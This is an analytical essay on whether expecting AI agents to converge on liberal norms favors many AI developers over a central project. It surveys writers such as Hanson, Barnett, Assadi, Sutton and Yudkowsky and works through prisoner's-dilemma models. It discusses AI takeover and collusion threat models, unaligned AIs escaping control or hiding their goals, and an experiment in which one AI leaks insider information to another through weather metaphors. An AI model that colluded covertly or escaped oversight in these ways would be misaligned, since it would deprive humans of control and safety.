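# How belief in cooperative AI societies shapes preferences for multipolar or centralized AI strategy

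## The two decisions at issue and the terms used to discuss them

AI strategy is the study of who should build very capable AI systems, under whose authority, and at what risk to everyone else. Most writing on it concerns the future development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, gives a demanding definition of AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that humans do, more cheaply than they do. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field.

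Writers disagree about how AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals by acting on their own, would treat one another. Some expect them to adopt property, contract and law much as human societies did. Others expect them to join together against humans, or expect competition to wear away whatever humans value. These expectations influence two practical decisions.

### The two decisions

One decision is how widely to spread control of advanced AI. At one extreme, a government runs all development as a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers this option for the United States and suggests that the President might be able to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept defense contracts. At the other extreme, many companies, states and individuals build and own AI independently. In late 2026 the United States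 is between these extremes, with several private companies in the lead and only soft commitments binding them. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, notes that the joint commitment six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on September 29 was voluntary and nonbinding. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls for the state to take over the AI companies, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes this.

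Government control is different from a single project, though. In a paper that the Greek outlet InfoCom covered in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others ask for auditors inside the leading companies, compulsory reporting and limits on how fast capabilities grow. A government could impose all of these without merging the companies.

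The other decision is how much effort to put into preventing human extinction by AI, where effort means research, money and, above all, delay. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and that Senator Bernie Sanders has cited Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects in *The standard case for delaying AI* that delay would also cause deaths, because it postpones the medicine that AI might produce. He thinks that people alive today are better off continuing AI development if they put the risk of extinction below about 15%, and that delay looks rational if they think the risk is very high. Hinton's range includes 15%, so two people who both accept his estimate could still disagree about delay.

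The two decisions can be made separately. Someone can want many developers because they put human survival first and believe that a world with several AI powers is safer for humans than a world with one.

### Who holds power, and by what rules

A world is multipolar when several actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Today's world is an example, because neither the United States nor China can order the other to change its government.

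The contrasting term is singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

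The philosopher Bostrom defines a singleton broadly. It can contain any number of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and it may do little more than enforce a few background conditions. He even counts the universal spread of a self-enforcing moral code, if the code is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behavior across the whole world. So a society of AIs that all obeyed one strict code and punished every defector could be a singleton without a ruler. A code that only forbade theft would probably not meet Bostrom's condition. There is no sharp line between these cases, which is a reason to distrust any argument that infers the absence of a singleton from the absence of a single ruler.

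Liberal norms are respect for property, contract, law and the freedom of agents with different values. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi gives the example of a man who sells ice cream on a beach. He has none of Amazon's legal or organizational resources, yet Amazon does not seize what he owns. For AIs, these norms might involve legal rights that corporations already have. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (lawsuits over harm).

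Norm convergence is the claim that interacting AI agents with different goals would come to follow liberal norms. The claim is about behavior and does not require the agents to like each other or anybody else. It also leaves open whom the norms would protect. If AIs honored every contract among themselves while jointly emptying human bank accounts, they would be colluding, which means cooperating with each other at the expense of outsiders. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises this worry using the example of the dodo, whose property human law never recognized.

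Value lock-in means that one set of values stays fixed for a very long time, with no practical way to revise it. Human rulers die and their successors disagree with them, but AI rulers might avoid this. Assadi observes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that AGI systems need not age, that digital error correction could preserve their values, and that it may be possible to reset a system whose goals have drifted. A singleton built on such systems is the obvious route to lock-in, but competition could also settle into a pattern that no participant can safely leave.

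### Unaligned AI and what might come after humans

An unaligned AI has goals that differ from those of the humans its makers meant it to serve. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) discusses another example, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, of an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximizing its profit.

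An AI can be unaligned without being violent. Assadi remarks that a paperclip maximizer could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. Alignment also does not make an AI safe for everybody. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), if a private company's AGI took orders only from the chief executive and then became too powerful for anyone to check, the likely result would be autocracy.

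A successor civilization is the society of AIs that would continue if humans died out or lost all influence. Barnett compares this with an asteroid large enough to end human life, which would leave no civilization. By contrast, AIs that killed every human might go on to build cities, do science and settle other planets. Humans could also lose control without a war, through gradual disempowerment, in which AIs replace them step by step in the economy, culture and the state. For example, a country's firms, newspapers and ministries might all come to run on AI through a series of replacements, each of which was sensible at the time.

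Whether a successor civilization would be any consolation depends partly on ethics. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, whoever has it. Suppose one future holds 10 billion humans with a well-being of 8 each, and another holds 100 billion AIs with a well-being of 1 each. The sums are 80 billion and 100 billion, so a total utilitarian prefers the AI future, even though each AI is much worse off than each human. If the AIs feel nothing, and only felt experience counts, their sum is zero and a total utilitarian prefers the human future.

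Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. Barnett illustrates this with a trade in which the world delays a cure for aging by 100 years, billions of people die earlier than they would have, and the probability of human extinction falls by one percentage point. Someone who cares only about people now alive would refuse, because one percent of eight billion is 80 million, far fewer than the billions who would die early. But if a quadrillion people could yet live, the same reduction saves ten trillion lives in expectation, and the trade looks worthwhile.

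That sum assumes that extinction leaves nothing of value behind, but this is in question when AIs are the cause. Longtermism alone does not determine whose future counts. Barnett uses the trade to identify people who care about the human species as such. He summarizes total utilitarianism combined with longtermism, without mentioning any species, as the view that what matters most is that the cosmos eventually fills with numerous happy beings.

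### Three things "decentralized" can mean

The word can refer to the number of developers, the number of AI agents, or the number of independent centers of power. A developer is an organization that builds advanced AI, and "decentralized development" properly means that many independent parties build and own it. An agent is a single running AI system. A center of power is any party, human or AI, that can refuse the others' demands and cannot be forced to comply.

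A company that runs a million copies of one model is one developer with a million agents. It is also one center of power, as long as it can switch off or retrain every copy. A million is a plausible number. According to InfoCom, Hinton and his co-authors think that fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models.

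Ten companies might have nearly identical models, perhaps because they all used the same data and methods. While the owners stay in control, there may well be ten centers of power. But if the AIs escape their owners' control, they could amount to a single bloc, because near-copies would tend to respond the same way to a proposal, including a proposal to revolt.

The three counts influence one another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains how merging several projects could remove more centers of power than the merged companies alone. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose malpractice. The rest of the world would have worse access to strong AI, because no competitors would be trying to sell it. The surviving project would probably also grow closer to the government, because the president would no longer have to divide attention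 among several projects. Good design could soften some of these effects, for instance by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, but the people who set such a policy could also reverse it.

### A single project and a singleton

Centralized development is a way of building AI in which one project does the work, or a few do it under one authority. A singleton is a condition of the world, and either can exist without the other.

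Forethought's 2026 proposal for an international project is an attempt at this. It is modeled on Intelsat, the treaty organization through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Nine founding countries would hold a temporary monopoly on AGI development. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to carry most decisions alone. Decisions about the AI's goals, its deployment, and the release of its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If the technology allowed it, each founder would keep one part of the encrypted weights. Each founder's leadership would have access to kill switches in the datacenters. The treaty would be provisional, with a permanent settlement due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

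The project might not give up its monopoly on time. *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. In this scenario, AI takes over the work of improving AI, progress speeds up sharply (an "intelligence explosion"), and the project's lead grows until nobody outside can restrain it. From then on, the project itself decides whether to hand power back. A treaty deadline is a weak protection if it arrives when the project is at its strongest. How likely this scenario is depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the explosion would be, and nobody knows any of the three.

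A race among many developers can also end with one winner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, both philosophers, model this with three lengths of time. They assume that the first sufficiently powerful AI attacks its potential rivals as soon as it can, and that it wins if

attack time < rival's lag + rival's defense time.

The averages in two of their examples can be read as days from when the first AI can start to plan. With an attack time of 6, a lag of 60 and a defense time of 3, the attack comes on day 6, but the defense would not have been ready until day 63. Only one AI survives, however many companies entered the race. With an attack time of 30, a lag of 15 and a defense time of 3, the rival is safe by day 18 and both survive. The figures are only illustrative, and the results depend heavily on the assumption that the leader attacks at the first opportunity. Still, the model shows that the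 number of developers at the start is a poor guide to how many powers remain at the end.

### The two camps, and an order for judging between them

The first camp expects norm convergence. Its members think AIs with different goals would want secure property and reliable contracts for much the same reasons humans do, and that humans living under the same law would also be protected. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says AIs that own property would be more reluctant to steal from humans or kill them, because doing so would undermine the security of property in general. People who think this way tend to favor many independent developers over central control. Some also give less weight to human extinction than longtermists usually do. Barnett, in *A reflection on the posts I have written*, calls the prospect "still incredibly awful, but not on a cosmic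 scale", since AIs could carry civilization on. Assadi, by contrast, offers property rights as a way to keep humans alive.

The second camp expects AIs to cooperate with each other and leave humans out, or expects competition to destroy what is valuable even if no one intends it. Bostrom writes that a world of many top-level powers may be unable to solve problems such as arms races, a wasteful scramble for the resources of space, and evolution toward outcomes that nobody wants. This camp favors central control, or coordination tight enough to have the same effect, and gives very high priority to preventing extinction. Some members value humanity's survival for its own sake, while others doubt that a successor civilization would be worth much. Membership is loose here as well. Assadi wrote one of the fuller accounts of how competition can lead to a world that almost no one would have chosen,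 using the spread of farming as his historical case.

The camps disagree on a few cruxes, or questions whose answers would change someone's conclusion, and the order in which a reader considers them matters. The first is whether AI agents would cooperate on liberal norms, because the case for trusting a society of AIs depends on it. The second is whether the agents would stay separate, since agents that cooperate too well act as one power and no longer need property or contracts. Both answers affect how likely humans are to survive. The third is how much a successor civilization would be worth, which affects how much is lost if humans do not survive and bears mainly on the decision about extinction. Any estimate of that worth is provisional until the reader has considered the fourth question, how competition changes values over time, since a civilization that starts out decent may not stay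 so. The risks of central control come last because, although a seizure of power or a permanent lock-in of bad values would be terrible, whether that is reason enough to reject a single project depends on how dangerous the alternative looks after the earlier questions.

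## How confidence in AI cooperation leads to a preference for decentralized development

People who trust AIs to get along with one another, and with humans, tend to want many parties to build them. There are several inferences between the trust and the policy, and it helps to number them:

1. No single AI will be able to dominate everybody else.
2. For an agent with almost any goal, trade is cheaper than war or theft.
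3. Humans learned norms such as property and contract as strategies for living together. These norms are not biological instincts, so AIs will adopt them too.
4. The society that results will be good, or at least tolerable.
5. Therefore many independent parties should develop advanced AI.
6. Therefore human extinction by AI matters less than longtermists suppose.

Steps 5 and 6 are separate conclusions from the first four steps, and neither follows from the other.

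Most of the material comes from the economist Robin Hanson, the technology nonprofit Foresight Institute, Matthew Barnett, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. None of the four reaches both conclusions by these steps alone.

### Step 1: no single AI can dominate

Barnett thinks that probably no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. His forecast allows for AIs becoming more intelligent than people. He says that genetically engineered humans might come to outdo everyone else at reasoning, persuasion and deception, but he would still expect them to work largely within existing institutions.

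A forecast about individual AIs doesn't cover what they could do as a group, though. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and command more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against us. So anyone who relies on step 1 also assumes that no coalition of AIs will dominate.

*Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, proposes fitting AIs into the voluntary cooperation that humans already practice, instead of building a singleton and hoping to give it the right values. The chapter argues that a participant that is small compared with the rest of the world has an interest in upholding the common rules, because under those rules it can get others to work toward its goals. Once one participant is nearly as large as everyone else together, the expectation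 that all dealings will be voluntary can collapse.

On this account, AIs cooperate because power is dispersed, so their cooperation cannot also be the reason to expect dispersal to be safe under all conditions. Barnett expects power to stay dispersed without much help, while Foresight thinks somebody has to keep it dispersed. If Foresight is right, the argument implies only that AIs will probably cooperate as long as that effort succeeds.

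### Step 2: trade is cheaper than war

Hanson gave the best-known version of this step in *Prefer Law To Values*, a blog post from October 2009. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists it among Hanson's main pieces on AI alignment, which Hanson has long debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson had asked his students what sort of robots they would like the future to contain, and most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones. Experts at a workshop the same month told him that the important thing was to give robots the right values, but he thought that they and the students had both overlooked the main issue.

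Hanson writes that if you had to leave your country and choose another, you would want people you knew and liked, cheap goods, demand for your skills, and little risk of robbery or violence. You would be unlikely to look for a place where people were short and sickly, or to choose one from survey data about its inhabitants' values. If you were retiring, demand for your skills would matter less, but the other things you wanted would matter just as much.

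He applies this to two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want capable, law-abiding robots for the same reasons they should want capable, law-abiding immigrants. Later, when robots are far ahead, humans will be like retirees, who have little labor to sell and mostly need the robots to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects human "retirement income" to buy a comfortable life at the edge of a very rich society. The Foresight Institute reposted this passage on its blog and called it one of the better accounts of how things should work out.

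The comparison depends heavily on that "if". A retiree abroad can usually go home, and the local police protect her partly because the locals expect to grow old themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* asks when robbing humans would pay. At first glance, a creature with the power to take a human's property will do so if

value of the property − cost of stealing it > value of what the human would produce with it.

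Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to an AI, and its human owner would use it to produce goods worth 20. Theft is worthwhile for the AI if it costs less than 80. As AI labor improves, the owner's output may fall to almost nothing by comparison, making theft worthwhile at any cost below about 100. The cost of overpowering the owner also falls. The remaining deterrent is legal, since taking land from humans could make every AI's own property less secure. The post's author at first thought law would protect humans only while AIs were about as weak as humans, but later moved somewhat toward Hanson's view.

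Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson answers that humans already live in peace with strangers through trade, contract, law and treaties. These methods require the parties to know what behavior to expect and to speak languages that others can translate, but not to share values. To keep the legal cost high, he recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and that the same institutions settle disputes within each group and between them.

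This would make it harder to single humans out. But it is advice, which AIs might have reasons not to follow. Two AIs that can settle a dispute in a second may not want to wait for a human court, and once AIs have their own court, humans could lose their property without any AI's ownership coming into doubt.

Barnett applies this argument to AIs that are plainly unaligned. He expects the first ones to be too weak to seize power and humans to be able to modify them or switch them off. These AIs might try to escape, or they might ask for legal rights. If humans grant the rights, he argues, the AIs no longer need to hide their goals and can bargain openly. A paperclip maximizer of roughly human ability would then do better by earning money than by committing fraud, because the authorities could deactivate it for fraud and it would then be unable to acquire paperclips.

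The example assumes an AI of roughly human ability, and a more capable one might expect to get away with the fraud. Whatever the laws are, an AI would also profit from breaking some of them. Barnett grants that some agents would never fit in, such as an AI that valued stealing for its own sake. He thinks these are a small minority, and that well-chosen rights would leave most of the others with no strong reason to harm anyone.

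For the later period, when AIs could harm humans easily, Barnett argues that the weaker a group becomes, the less anyone gains by attacking it. Hunter-gatherers today, for example, rarely get in the way of other people's plans, so few people have a reason to fight them. One objection is that humans destroy wild animals without hostility, by clearing the forests where the animals live. Barnett thinks humans would fare better than animals because they can negotiate agreements, because AIs that expect to become obsolete may want a norm that protects the obsolete, and because humans may upgrade themselves.

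I find the second reason the most interesting and the hunter-gatherer example the least reassuring. Farmers took land from foragers for thousands of years, and posing no threat did little to protect foragers whose land was valuable.

### Step 3: norms are learned

Barnett supports this step with a historical argument. Humans adopted property rights, contract law and financial institutions over time because they worked, and only later came to feel that honoring a contract was right. He thinks biology supplies more basic, physical preferences, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees Celsius to one at 10. If norms come from the need to coordinate, rational AIs should arrive at similar ones.

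Barnett also gives an example of norms failing, which is that cheating at school with ChatGPT spread quickly because it worked. He expects schools to respond, perhaps by making students write under supervision. This supports his claim that behavior follows incentives. But schools can respond because teachers have authority over students, and it is less clear who would correct AIs that had become more capable than their supervisors.

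Barnett limits the prediction to AIs that face "similar problems in similar situations", and AIs may not face them. The abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, traces the value of law to human limitations. People can retain and process only so much information, are prone to favoritism, and find it hard to coordinate spontaneously in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. They might still want peace but find another way to keep it that has no place for humans.

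Confidence in AI cooperation also rests on the assumption that AIs would adopt norms as people do. Even if every rule of property is a cultural invention, people may be born ready to absorb their group's rules. A child who wants her elders' approval will pick up whatever norms they have, but an AI without that desire might obey a rule only while someone could enforce it.

Sutton's optimism about AI cooperation depends on somebody building the right environment. In a Singapore lecture covered in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that people raised where cooperation is not rational will not cooperate, and that we should change the world AIs live in instead of the AIs themselves. By that reasoning, AIs trained in a ruthless market might learn to be ruthless. Sutton also admits that humans are often bad at cooperating, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against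 “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

### Step 4: the society is good, or at least tolerable

Hanson and Barnett both defend the weaker half of this step. Hanson points out that interest rates have long been high and wages are now far above subsistence, so modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants. At 5% a year, for example, a family's $1,000 would grow to about $131,500 in a century. If the whole economy grew at 10% a year over the same period, the family would be much richer, but its share of the economy would fall by a factor of about 105. Hanson accepts that the descendants might be outbid for things in limited supply, such as houses with a sea view.

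Barnett compares humans with the landowning aristocracy of the Industrial Revolution, which lost its dominance over a century or two while many of its members stayed rich. Most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. But the outcome varied by country, and Russian landowners lost nearly everything in 1917. Dwarkesh Patel similarly told Sutton in a 2025 interview that the Industrial and Bolshevik Revolutions were both change, and that he would want to know which kind was coming before he agreed to it.

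Barnett's standard for "tolerable" is fairly low. He concedes that AIs might extort wealth from humans, but argues that humans would still be no worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs create so much. He admits that he has not fully defended this claim. The argument also depends on the extortion stopping somewhere, and an AI that can demand half of what humans own could presumably demand the rest later.

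The case for many developers depends on a society that is "good" in the sense of being tolerable for the humans in it, while the case for worrying less about extinction depends on one that would be worth having even with no humans in it.

### The conclusion about who should build AI

Even if all four steps hold, they support decentralized development only with a further claim about the disadvantages of central control. A singleton in Bostrom's sense can even be a liberal democracy, so cooperative AIs could also live under a single authority. Cooperative AIs make it less dangerous to have many developers, but they may also make it less dangerous to have only one.

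In *The future of AI*, Sutton says that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both we should avoid centralized control based on fear and seek decentralized cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. BetaKit reports that his examples of central control include letters calling for a pause, limits on computing power, and efforts to align AIs with people's goals. He likens these to tariffs, sanctions and controls on speech. In Singapore he warned that central authorities may take too much power and become authoritarian, or slow everything down with friction.

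That warning is about what people do with power, so it is a separate argument for decentralization and would be just as strong if AIs never cooperated. Sutton's category of central control is also broad enough to include a treaty that paused AI development, while Hanson lists treaties among the ways that strangers keep the peace. Contracts usually need a court to enforce them, so decentralized cooperation may need a good deal of central enforcement.

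Sutton acts on his view. The Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2023, makes its AI research freely available so that no country can control it.

Hanson concludes that people should work on good law and worry less about robots' values, but his retirement comparison does not cover how many companies should build the robots. He does not dismiss the danger, since he accepts that war and theft still happen.

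Barnett supports lighter regulation and faster development, a policy that favors having many developers but is not the same as decentralization. The prospect of peaceful integration is only one of his reasons. He also believes that societies tend to overregulate new technologies, and he gives great weight to the lives AI-driven medicine might save. His proposal for AI rights would work with any number of developers, and he thinks it is compatible with keeping some controls on AIs.

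### The conclusion about extinction

Confidence in AI cooperation could reduce concern about extinction by making it seem less likely or less bad. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction at 10% and the loss at 100 units, for an expected loss of 10. If the first four steps persuade her that AIs will mostly leave humans alone, she might lower the probability to 4%, which reduces the expected loss to 4. If she instead keeps the probability at 10% but decides that a successor civilization would be worth 70% as much as ours, the loss falls to 30 units and the expected loss to 3.

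Step 6 is about the second kind of discount, which AI cooperation does little to support. If AIs have killed every human, the first four steps have failed for humans. The successor civilization would consist of AIs that were perhaps decent to one another but certainly not to us. Such a society is possible, since some peoples have kept the law at home while massacring their neighbors. But we can infer little about it from evidence that AIs would respect everyone's property. The argument is stronger if humans die out peacefully or only lose influence.

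Barnett bases the discount mainly on moral impartiality between humans and AIs. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he compares AIs replacing humans to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. This impartiality would apply equally to AIs living under a dictator, if their lives went well.

Sutton makes a different argument. He told Patel that succession to AIs or augmented humans is inevitable for four reasons: no government or organization gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton grants that the outcome could be bad, but he encourages people to regard AIs as offspring and take pride in them. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that in 2023 Sutton suggested treating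 some AIs more like citizens than tools, while excluding systems such as self-driving cars.

Sutton's first reason is political, so it can change. A world authority that could stop AI research everywhere would remove that reason, and succession would no longer be inevitable. Someone who dreads succession could therefore accept his analysis and conclude that the world needs more central control.

The two conclusions are logically independent, and people do hold one without the other. Some people want several AI powers because they think this makes human survival more likely. An impartial utilitarian may care little whether humans or AIs inherit the future, but still prefer a single project because she expects rival developers to waste resources on conflict.

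### From distrust of AIs to central control

The opposite inference starts from the expectation that AIs will collude or that competition will be destructive. Yudkowsky is the best-known source of the collusion argument. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response to the Foresight book, summarizes his view that humans cannot survive just by ensuring there are many equally powerful AGIs with different goals. The AGIs might cooperate so well that they function as one. They could respect every check and balance with each other while acting toward humans something like an unchecked government.

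Foresight's chapter concedes that AIs might out-cooperate humans, because AIs could read one another's source code and prove how the other would behave, which humans cannot do. It also describes an experiment in which De Witt and colleagues gave an AI negative inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about Microsoft as an investment, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI worked out the hidden meaning and adjusted its investment advice.

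If AIs can collude like this, having many of them is poor protection. A single project would not necessarily be safer, since copies of one model may conspire even more easily. The case for central control also depends on whether one authority could monitor the AIs better than many owners could, or could prevent anyone from building them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for something closer to prevention. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think that humans would, by default, lose control of superhuman AI if they built it. *Book Review* specifies that the claim in their title concerns superintelligence built with anything close to current techniques and under anything like present conditions. "Anyone" includes a careful government project. Their argument therefore supports stopping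 everybody, which would take strong central enforcement but no central developer. It also does not depend on how AIs treat one another, because on their account a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone.

*Humble Superintelligence* (2026) agrees with them that extinction is a significant possibility, but not that it is nearly certain. It argues that we might design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral. On this view, the AI's character is again decisive, contrary to Hanson, but the question of how many such AIs there should be remains open.

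The case for centralization that rests on Bostrom's worry about arms races and similar competition assumes that the central power would be competent and reasonably decent. Foresight adds that trying to create such a power could start a war. If a nuclear-armed state believed, even wrongly, that a rival's AI was about to take over the world, it would have a reason to strike first. This objection is serious for one country's project but weaker for a project that its rivals have joined. A race among many developers has the same problem as soon as one of them seems to be pulling ahead.

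### Four positions

| What AIs will do | Preferred strategy | Who comes closest | What the inference still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate under rules that also protect humans | Many developers, or at least no central control | Sutton; Foresight Institute; Barnett and Hanson in part | A reason to think central control would be worse |
| Compete destructively | A singleton, or very tight coordination | Bostrom | A central power that is competent and decent |
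| Cooperate with each other and leave humans out | Strict control, or a ban on building them | Yudkowsky | A way to control or stop AI that does not rely on AIs checking each other |
| Fail to cooperate reliably | Dispersed power, so that rivals restrain each other | A commenter on *Prefer Law To Values* | Rivals that stay separate, and conflicts that humans survive |

The third position breaks the usual pattern because its holders are more confident in AI cooperation than the optimists are. They also think AIs will make and keep agreements, but they expect those agreements to leave humans out.

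The fourth position is harder to find in a pure form. The commenter on Hanson's post doesn't trust AIs to be good and points to 6,000 years in which people with small advantages used them to oppress everyone else. The commenter writes that a fair market might exist if AIs are "plentiful and reciprocally competitive" and the law has effective ways to prevent centralized power. Foresight leans toward this position when it praises the United States Constitution for setting institutions against each other instead of relying on the good intentions of any of them. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor. That would require most AIs to be good, so his view fits the first position better.

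Some arguments for decentralized development do not depend on any view about AI cooperation. For example, Forethought argues that merging AI projects would leave fewer outsiders able to expose malpractice. This argument is about human institutions, and it would hold even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

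## Judging whether AI agents would settle on cooperative norms

Hanson and Barnett expect AIs to keep agreements because doing so is in their interest. Game theorists usually use the prisoner's dilemma to study when this is true. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray, without seeing the other's choice. Each gets R if both cooperate, and a lower payoff, P, if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets T, the highest payoff, and the cooperator gets the lowest. Betrayal gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet only once will betray each other, although both would have preferred R.

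### Why repetition helps

Now suppose the players keep meeting, with no known last meeting, and each cooperates until the other betrays and then betrays forever. Let δ (delta) be the value a player puts on a payoff in the next round, as a fraction of the same payoff now. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Betraying brings T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

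δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a player who defects gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If T rises to 20, the player gains 17 now and the later losses stay the same, so the threshold rises to 17/19, or about 0.89. For a perfectly patient player, δ is the chance of another round, so the threshold corresponds to an expected total of two rounds when T is 5 and nine or ten when T is 20.

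It's unclear whether AIs would have a high δ. Some might care about payoffs centuries away. But developers often replace a model within a year or so, and a model that expects to be replaced has little reason to care about later payoffs unless its goals extend beyond its deployment.

The condition also shows only that cooperation can last once it exists. If two players betray each other from the start, neither has a reason to change. If both know which round is the last, they will betray in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

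### When betrayal removes the victim

In this game, the victim is the one who punishes, so an AI that kills its trading partner or takes everything the partner owns need not worry about retaliation.

Let A be the traitor's payoff in each later round, when it has the victim's property but can no longer trade with him. A replaces P in the formula. If A is 2, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. If A is 4, no value of δ is high enough, because the traitor is better off in every round than if it had cooperated. A more patient agent then finds betrayal more attractive, since it gives more weight to the gains in later rounds.

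Only third parties can change this. Suppose they refuse to deal with the traitor, which lowers its payoff by 2 per round. A then falls from 4 to 2, and cooperation can last again if δ is at least 0.67. For this to work, the third parties have to find out about the betrayal, be willing to lose the traitor's business, and think that the victim's treatment concerns them. The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, whom the economist Avner Greif studied, refused to hire any agent who had cheated a member of their coalition, which protected members but no one else.

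### Fear of being next

Assadi thinks AIs would care about how humans were treated, because each AI would fear being the next victim. He asks why the rest of the United States does not expropriate Alaska, which he estimates has about $1 trillion in wealth outside federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He gives some weight to other Americans' concern for Alaskans, but thinks the main reason is that expropriation would make everyone else's property insecure. People who expect to lose what they make stop working and investing, which leaves less for everyone to buy, including people who are never robbed.

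In this example, each of the other Americans would gain only about $3,000. An AI takeover would offer a larger gain at first, because humans own nearly everything. Assadi expects AIs to acquire most property gradually by earning and investing. If he is right, theft would be most tempting before AIs are strong enough to do it easily, and by the time they are, humans would own a small part of a very large economy.

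His evidence that expropriation does harm is Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and land. In the AXRP interview he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Expropriation was not the only cause, because a civil war was going on at the same time. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the country needed, so the example is weak evidence about what would happen if AIs took property from humans who had stopped producing anything.

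Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, presses this objection. AIs might draw the line between those who do useful work and those who don't, which would leave useful AIs with nothing to fear. Like Barnett, Assadi replies that AIs would want to protect the obsolete because they expect to become obsolete themselves and live on property they acquired earlier. Even if the best AIs have no such fear, they may still need the labor of the others. Filan imagines a workforce of 60% top AIs and 40% weaker ones, where robbing humans could cause the weaker ones to strike or demand higher wages.

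Filan points out that the top AIs might then prefer to seize the weaker AIs' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could destroy the hardware first, and that small, cheap models may always be the best choice for repetitive work. The second answer seems stronger to me, since anyone who owns valuable computers has a strong reason to make them hard to destroy.

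A harder problem for Assadi's argument is that AIs may respect one another's property but not humans'. He treats secure property as a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to, but "property for AIs only" could be one too. An AI that knows it will become obsolete has a reason to protect obsolete AIs' property. It also knows it will never become human, so that reason doesn't extend to humans. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that future coalitions would probably mix humans and AIs. He adds that denying AIs rights would make the line between humans and AIs salient, as slavery did with race in Haiti, where the new ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

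History offers some support for both sides. Assadi argues that Andrew Jackson's expulsion of the Cherokees was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes could no longer trust American promises and the wars with them became more costly. Yet Georgia distributed Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, and the winners could buy and sell it like any other land. Taking the land did not make white Americans doubt one another's land titles, because everyone understood whom the rule excluded.

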